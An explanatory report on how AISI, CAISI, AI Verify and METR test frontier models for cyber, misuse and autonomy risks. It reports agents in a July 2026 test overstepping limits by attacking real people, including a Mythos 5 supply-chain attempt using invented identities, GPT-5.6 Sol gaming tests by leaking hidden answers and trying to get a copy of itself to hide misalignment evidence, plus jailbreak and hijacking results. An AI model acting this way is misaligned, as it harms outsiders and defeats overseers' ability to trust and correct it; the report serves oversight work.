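By the summer, ranges without defences were too easy to show differences between the best models. AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no attack route planted by its designers, so a model has to find its own.

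AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, covers three OpenAI models, all tested with their cyber safeguards off. The agent's task was to gain administrator control of the part of a network that held a fictional company's research. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

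Twelve successes in 12 independent runs give a 95% lower bound of about 78% on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under these conditions, by the same reasoning that turned 60 failures into an upper bound. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra's.

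These results defeat a stronger inability claim than those from The Last Ones did, namely that a model cannot find its own way through a hardened company network. But a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The runs therefore cannot show that the Astra models could have broken in from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol failed despite the extra access, which supports an inability claim somewhat better than failure without it would.

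Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to notice the attack and respond. One Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the network had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that real companies accumulate. These differences make the simulated network easier to attack than a real one in some ways and harder in others. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided, but said the test did not prove that they could reliably defeat any hardened organisation or evade a capable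 security team.

AISI regards the results as a minimum because it expects that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which matters for a safety case because many risk models involve a person using the AI rather than an AI working alone.

### Turning red-team effort into an estimate of risk

When a model is this capable, its developer can't argue that it is unable to cause harm and has to rely on safeguards. AISI's range results don't show whether safeguards work, because AISI ran those tests with safeguards switched off. It tests safeguards separately by having red-teamers try to get past them.

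According to CEPA, AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let users get help with biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. The fixes made the model safer, but they don't rule out weaknesses that AISI didn't find. If skilled attackers can nearly always get past safeguards eventually, a safety case has to argue from how hard it is for them to do so.

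In June 2025 AISI published *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, in which Clymer and colleagues show how a hypothetical developer could make such a case. The developer first has red-teamers attack the model with its safeguards on, and records how much effort they need to get harmful help. It converts that effort into the delay and cost a real misuser would face. It then estimates how many misusers would give up and how much harm the rest would do.

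Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful project needs answers to 40 dangerous questions, and red-teamers take five hours on average to get each answer past the safeguards. The safeguards then delay the project by 40 × 5 = 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. If the developer also closes the user's account after every fourth answer, and a replacement costs $50, the user needs about ten replacement accounts, which cost about $500.

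Suppose 100 people a year begin such a project. With no safeguards, 30 of them would get all the answers, and each of those 30 would have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, so the expected number of disasters is 0.3 a year. If only three would persist through the 200 extra hours, the expected number falls to 0.03 a year. The developer can then compare that figure with the level of risk it has called acceptable.

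Suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, and it cuts the time needed to get each answer to 15 minutes. The delay drops to ten hours and most of the 30 would probably persist, so the risk rises back towards 0.3 even though the model has not changed. Because a pre-release report quickly becomes outdated, the developer has to keep red-teaming after release and update the estimate as new attacks appear.

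An outside red team such as AISI's can measure the hours used in the first step. That measurement is useful only if the red-teamers are at least as skilled as the misusers, and a misuser who copies a published attack needs very little skill. The number of people who persist is much harder to know. No one can run an experiment on would-be terrorists, so the developer has to guess from weaker evidence, and in the example that guess accounts for the whole tenfold reduction in risk. The calculation is still useful because the developer has to state the guess, and a reviewer can then dispute it.

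Open-weight models limit what safeguards can achieve. Someone who wants to misuse a closed model can wait for an equally capable open one and run it without safeguards. Haigh expects open models with cyber skills comparable to Astra's during 2027. A safety case for a closed model may therefore show that its safeguards keep the added risk low for some months, but it can't show that the same capabilities will remain unavailable to misusers.

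### The July 2026 incident

AISI's method of drawing out a model's full ability caused a serious incident in July 2026. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

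The most serious sequence was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people will install. A Mythos 5 agent submitted such code to a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

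AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. They had not broken out of their test environment. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. The instructions named the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but OpenAI (2026) notes that they gave no explicit rules for using the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This error explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed.

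AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not revisited that decision quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff shut everything down within about an hour.

The incident also made the test a less reliable measurement, because some runs used material left by others. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's model had left exposed. These runs are not independent, so an evaluator can't use them in calculations like the 60-attempt bound.

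Irregular, a private testing company, found the same problem as AISI at about the same time. A configuration mistake had given OpenAI models internet access during exercises that were meant to be offline, and one model attacked a real website whose address matched the name of the fictional target. OpenAI responded by reviewing how it agrees the scope of outside tests and how it decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. That should make the tests safer, but it could also give OpenAI more say over how outsiders test its models.

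### What AISI changed, and who investigated

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, after tightening its controls on internet access, introducing live monitoring and changing how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access. This is safer, but a real attacker can look things up and download tools, which is one more reason to treat the Zero Energy scores as a minimum.

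In August AISI also said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, but the two were still working out its scope. METR does not appear to have published a review by early December. The detailed public investigations came from AISI, which designed the test, and Anthropic, which built the model responsible for most of the actions. Both had a stake in the outcome, but they at least published separate accounts, AISI's own study and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), both on 23 October.

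AISI's researchers wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had attacked real people because it thought they were part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulated copy of the original test. They gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful.

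Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Editing the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was strongest in Mythos 5.

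The targets in these repeat experiments were simulated, so the model correctly concluded that they were, even where its reasons were bad. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence than the original incident of what the model would do to real people. But this offers little reassurance, because in the original incident the model drew the same conclusion about targets that were real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Developers who accept this advice cannot leave a bad test result out of a safety case merely because the model seemed to know it was in a test.

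## Government testing in the United States and Singapore

Like AISI, the American centre CAISI (now CAISSI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It announced the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. Later that year, CAISI and AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results. The detailed evaluations that CAISI has published since 2025 mainly cover Chinese models and use American models for comparison.

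Singapore's AI Verify instead helps companies test the products they build on top of AI models, such as a bank's customer service assistant. Its evidence therefore supports a different kind of claim.

### The American mandate after 2025

The Trump administration renamed the American institute in 2025 and changed its purpose. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the institute's duties as of late 2026. They include leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, comparing American systems with those of adversaries, and looking for backdoors (hidden behaviours that someone can trigger later) in foreign models. CAISSI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American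 technology by foreign governments, so the same office measures the risks of American products and defends those products abroad.

CAISI is to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These examples do not include a model escaping its developer's control, but the centre does some work on that risk. ExecutiveGov reported that in October 2026 the centre helped write ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an agent undermines the controls on it during training or testing.

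In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its two agreements from 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements cover testing before and after release, and that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none.

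### From nine scores to "eight months behind"

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) illustrates CAISI's method. It describes tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look weak. It ran the model on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup.

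| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Capture-the-flag hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
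| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition maths | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition maths | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition maths | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Combined ability score | All nine | 1,260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

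CAISI combines the scores with a method based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are therefore e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the gap between their abilities. CAISI scales the abilities so that a gap of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4, so its odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, the method predicts that GPT-5.5 will succeed about 93% of the time.

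CAISI then compared the score with those of earlier models and found DeepSeek V4 level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, the model appeared about as good as American models only two months old. The wider gap shows up on tests that DeepSeek left out, including PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private so that no developer can train on it.

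DeepSeek had a commercial reason to make its model look strong, whereas a developer writing an inability argument benefits if its model looks weak. The remedy in both cases is for an outsider to pick the tests in advance and include some that the developer has never seen.

The combined score can mislead a reader concerned with one kind of harm. DeepSeek V4 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and maths tests, but 14 points behind on hacking. A safety case about cyberattacks needs the hacking score, which was DeepSeek's least certain result in this evaluation because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated the rest.

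Developers of closed models may argue that a release adds little risk because attackers can already download an open model that is nearly as good. To make that argument, they need to know how far open models lag in the relevant field. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in cyber ability, so it lagged by six months overall and four months in cyber.

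CAISI gave every model the same simple agent software, or harness, and the same token budget. Going by OpenAI's advice on harnesses, the scores are therefore better for ranking the models than for arguing that any one of them lacks a capability.

### A model that refuses the request and does the work

CAISI also tests safeguards. In September 2025, it evaluated three DeepSeek models. The most secure of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in material they read, such as an email, which is known as hijacking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that the results show "American AI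 dominates".

Not every Chinese model shares these weaknesses. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Attacks that CAISI's software developed specifically for the model did work, though it resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models tested.

In CAISI's tests for cyber misuse, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, even with a jailbreak. It refused none of ten tasks that required it to build working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) but did not mention malice. A developer who cited only the 30 requests could claim that the model's safeguards stop it from helping hackers, but that would be false for any hacker who did not mention a malicious purpose.

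CAISI's biology test measures whether the model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are right. A model that invents a detailed but useless procedure would look as dangerous as one that gives a correct one. The test can therefore support a claim about how often safeguards block such questions, but a claim about how much the model would really help someone make a weapon also requires a test of accuracy.

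In its capability tests, CAISI switched off the filters around the American models but left their refusal training in place. AISI prefers to test a version without either, since refusals can hide what a model can do. This is a serious problem for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals. CAISI acknowledges that its safeguard results show only how easily someone could misuse such a model through prompts.

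### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had put the model online on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their findings on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used only a few tests because they had little time and limited options for running the model.

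One was ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. The worst outcome is that an attacker can run any code they like on the target machine. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best models did on about 20 of the 41 flaws. By the same reasoning as for 60 failures in a row, 41 failures give a 95% upper bound of about 7% on Kimi K3's success rate. This assumes that the tasks are independent, which they probably aren't, because all the flaws are in the same software.

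The other main test was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but it took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts. NIST concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

The two results together show the risk of relying on one test. Someone who saw only the ExploitBench result might have concluded that Kimi K3 was too weak to carry out a serious attack, but taking complete control of a badly defended network evidently didn't require the skill that ExploitBench measures at its top level.

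Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes' findings came four days before the planned release of the weights, and neither institute had the power to delay that release.

### What a government can add, and what it keeps to itself

Governments can use their secret knowledge to choose better risk models, as Goemans and colleagues suggested. Their weapons scientists, for example, know at which steps most people who try to make a chemical or biological weapon fail. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across the US government who give feedback on CAISI's evaluations and may take part in them. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings.

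Suppose a public set of biology questions covers ten steps in producing a pathogen, and a model answers nearly all the questions badly. A specialist with access to secret records might know that past attempts failed at just two steps, and that the model is good at both. The model would then be dangerous despite its low public score. The specialist could tell the developer to strengthen the safeguards, but could not publish the reason, because doing so would reveal to would-be attackers which two steps to work on.

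A secret result can therefore change what a developer does without giving anyone else much reason to believe the developer's safety case. A reader who learns only that the government tested a model cannot check for poor coverage, weak elicitation, sandbagging or testing of a different checkpoint, or tell whether the developer ignored objections.

In 2026 the American government kept more of its work from the public, and much of it had no obvious connection to weapons secrets. On 3 August the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced American models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a test of the models' hacking capabilities. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the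 metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework. It was still unpublished in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). If a developer says its model did well under this framework, the public cannot tell what that result means.

Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. In November, the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing its research. It also had no permanent leader.

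Evaluators can protect test questions and still publish useful results. On 28 October, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with CAISSI. Its 600 questions concern procedures that could be used for good or bad purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale withholds the test data, but it described the method and gave summary results for about 30 models. On average, the models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as possibly dangerous.

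DualChem is meant to show how much a novice could gain from a model. A model's accuracy on the questions is only indirect evidence of that, since a novice may not know what to ask or how to carry out the answer. Because the questions are secret, outsiders also cannot check the answer key for errors. An independent specialist could inspect the questions in confidence and publish an opinion on their quality, which would give readers some of the assurance they lose by not being able to run the test themselves.

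### AI Verify tests the application

AI Verify's original toolkit consists of technical tests and process checks. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications, for example, could run a technical test to compare the system's error rates for men and women. For the process checks, the bank would answer questions about how it built and manages the system, and cite documents that support its answers. It might have to show who decided which error rates to compare, and why.

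Process checks supply some of the evidence that Feakins and colleagues found missing from AI safety cases. But when a company does its own AI Verify assessment, it chooses the documents and judges its own answers. The result is a more orderly self-assessment, which becomes independent evidence only if an outsider reviews it.

The original toolkit suited systems that sort or predict, such as the loan model. For language models, the AI Verify Foundation offers Project Moonshot, an open-source tool that combines benchmarks with red-teaming. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a separate body at Nanyang Technological University, researches the safety of advanced models and represents the country in the international network of such institutes.

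In February 2025, the foundation and its parent agency started the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations using generative AI applications with 16 outside firms that specialise in testing. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and according to TechNode Global the applications covered ten industries, including finance and healthcare.

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives two reasons for testing applications separately from the models inside them. First, tolerance for error depends on the use, and is much lower for a clinical tool than for a customer service chatbot. Second, an application has more places where something can go wrong, because a company has connected the model to its own data and systems. For example, a model that summarises text accurately can still mislead a doctor if the hospital's software gives it the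 wrong patient's file.

### A hospital example

For example, suppose a hospital wants to use a language model to draft the summary that a patient takes home. The hazard is a dangerous error, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy.

An outside testing firm has the application summarise 300 past cases, and doctors compare each draft with the patient's full record. They find no dangerous errors. By the usual calculation, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. If the hospital produces 20,000 summaries a year, as many as 200 could still contain a dangerous error.

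The hospital therefore has a doctor check every draft. To measure how well this works, the testers plant errors in some drafts, and the doctors catch 90% of them. That leaves up to 20 dangerous errors a year. If the summaries doctors now write without the application contain about 50 such errors a year, the hospital has a reasonable argument that the application makes patients safer.

The 90% figure is the weakest part, because doctors who know they are in a trial will probably read carefully. If a year of good drafts makes them careless and they catch only half the errors, up to 100 will reach patients, twice as many as before. The assurance case should therefore include a plan to keep planting errors after the launch and to stop using the application if the doctors miss too many.

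According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, the pilot needed human experts at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. This example also needs people at every step. Software can count how many words of a summary match the record, but someone with medical training has to decide which differences could hurt a patient.

This evidence is of little use for judging whether the underlying model has catastrophic capabilities. The testers never asked it to attack a network or design a toxin, and a model that can do both might also write excellent summaries. Evidence about catastrophic risk doesn't help the hospital much either, since a model too weak to cause a catastrophe may still get a dose wrong. If the provider replaces the model with a newer version, the hospital has to repeat its tests, even if the provider's safety case for that version is sound.

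### After the pilot

Singapore used the pilot to draft a Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications. As AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* explains, it began with four risks:

- hallucination, meaning false statements that the model makes up;
- undesirable content;
- disclosure of private data;
- vulnerability to adversarial attack.

The last of these overlaps with CAISI's hijacking tests. A bank's assistant that reads customers' emails could encounter hidden instructions like those CAISI planted for GLM-5.2. CAISI's result would help the bank choose a model, but the bank would still need to test its own assistant, because the damage from a hijacking depends on what the assistant is permitted to do.

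In July 2025 the pilot became a continuing programme. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, says the programme connects companies with specialist testers to lower barriers to adoption, inform testing standards and help a market for AI assurance grow. These aims give the organisers some reason to want good results, so a hospital's managers should ask who chose the tests, as they would with a developer's own evaluation.

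Agents complicate this sort of testing because they act as well as write. At an international meeting, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo warned that agents bring new risks of malfunction and weaker human oversight, according to Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI*. In the hospital example, a doctor can correct a bad draft before the patient sees it. If an agent also sent prescriptions to the pharmacy, the doctor might find an error too late to protect the patient, even with the 90% catch rate.

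### Getting the same answer twice

Singapore, the United States and Britain also belong to what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Its members have held joint exercises in which several institutes run the same tests on the same model. In the first, in November 2024, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the scores. In a 2025 exercise on agents, Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity.

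CAISI's own publications contain several examples of the same problem. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on maths when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which only tells the model how to lay out its answer. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it uses different prompts, agent software and token budgets. CAISI also warns that testing a model through its developer's online service may give different results from testing downloaded weights, especially for safeguards.

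Even for the same model and benchmark, CAISI's scores can differ between reports. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 lists a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, published later the same month, lists GLM-5.2 at 24%. NIST doesn't explain the difference, which is nearly three times the standard error. If a developer had set a capability threshold at 22%, the model would have been below it in the first report and above it in the second.

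## METR: measuring how long a task an AI can complete

METR's main measurement is based on how long a skilled person needs to do the same work, which is easier to understand than an ExploitBench score for anyone who doesn't know that benchmark. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes with a stated probability. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, since models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

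### From human hours to a curve

METR starts with a set of automatically gradable tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 (METR, 2026). One task, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, is to speed up a program for trade executions by writing custom code for graphics chips, which takes human programmers about eight hours.

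METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate instead.

METR then chooses agent software for the model on a small practice set and runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, all this typically takes at least one to two weeks.

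The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as CAISI's, with ln h as the model's ability and ln t as the task's difficulty. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/b).

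OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to a forum post by tdko (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The ratio of the two is about 5.5, which makes b about 0.81, and the rest of the curve follows:

| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
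| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The last row is an extrapolation, since hardly any of METR's tasks took people that long. The curve also averages over very different tasks. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore help it less than if it had an even chance of success on every task.

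A single headline figure may not show how reliable a model is. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, twice GPT-5's, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Opus 4.5 was much better than GPT-5 at long tasks but hardly any better at finishing short ones reliably.

### A margin below the danger level

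To use a horizon in an inability argument, a developer also needs to estimate how long a task the threat requires. Suppose an evaluator judges that a model would need to complete 40-hour tasks at least half the time to copy itself onto rented computers and stay hidden there. GPT-5's horizon is about one-seventeenth of that, or roughly four doublings short. If horizons double every four months, that margin of safety will be gone in about 16 months. The 40-hour figure is also a guess about what the threat involves, and timing people on software tasks cannot confirm it.

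For its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR had access to the model for four weeks before release and used the model's time horizon to judge whether it could carry out any of METR's three main threat models. METR did not assess misuse, persuasion or the model's alignment. It concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or rogue replication, in which a model copies itself and runs outside anyone's control.

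That conclusion covers models that did not yet exist, so METR had to project future capabilities. Its report on a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, explains that METR checks whether the new model fits the historical trend, extends the trend forward, and compares the predicted capabilities with its threat models. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of the range is under six hours, far short of the 40 hours in the example. Because the projection allows for some improvement, small differences between the tested checkpoint and the released model are also less worrying.

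The projection holds only if the new model is the same kind of model as the earlier ones, and METR could not establish that by testing. For both models, it asked OpenAI for assurances about matters that only OpenAI could see. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max involved no critical changes to "affordances, architectures or training incentives" (affordances are the tools and access a model has). A change in architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it, so reviewers reading transcripts would miss deliberate underperformance. Training that happened to reward low scores on dangerous tasks would make the measured horizon too short. METR says that many of its checks against badly underestimating the model depend on such assurances. A safety case that cites the horizon as independent evidence therefore also relies on the developer's assurances.

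### Too few long tasks

METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if the model fails often enough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. Once a model solves nearly all the shorter tasks and many of the long ones, a few results can move the estimate by many hours. The first estimate for Opus 4.5 had an upper limit of more than 20 hours, four times the central figure. According to The Decoder, METR attributed this to limited data.

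By May 2026, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. It added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. An inability argument needs an upper bound on what the model can do, and this estimate gives only a lower bound. If a threat requires completing 40-hour tasks, for example, the estimate doesn't show whether Mythos Preview was below that level or well past it.

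Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing three people on a 100-hour task takes 300 hours of skilled work and gives METR only one task, if they all finish. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member doubted that colleagues could build software tasks of the same type hard enough to measure models through the end of 2026. Agents had already done some very well-specified jobs that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested.

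### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol estimate

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer.

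The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with these runs:

| How METR scores the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks.

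Each method has a flaw. Scoring a cheating run as a failure makes the horizon too short if the model could have solved the task honestly, and underestimating the model is the dangerous error in an inability argument. Scoring the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out avoids both mistakes, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval stretches to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how much a model cheats.

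METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test contributed little to it, and some of the other evidence came from OpenAI.

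METR also found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly. OpenAI had noticed incidents inside the company and told METR about them, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. But in some of these incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A developer who wants to cite good behaviour in a safety case would first have to rule that out, and METR says outsiders can't do so without deep access to the company's internal systems.

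### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, reports new measurements of public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Estimating task lengths requires fewer resources than timing people, but it makes the scale less reliable. If tasks estimated at 40 hours really take 20, the model's measured horizon is twice as long as it should be.

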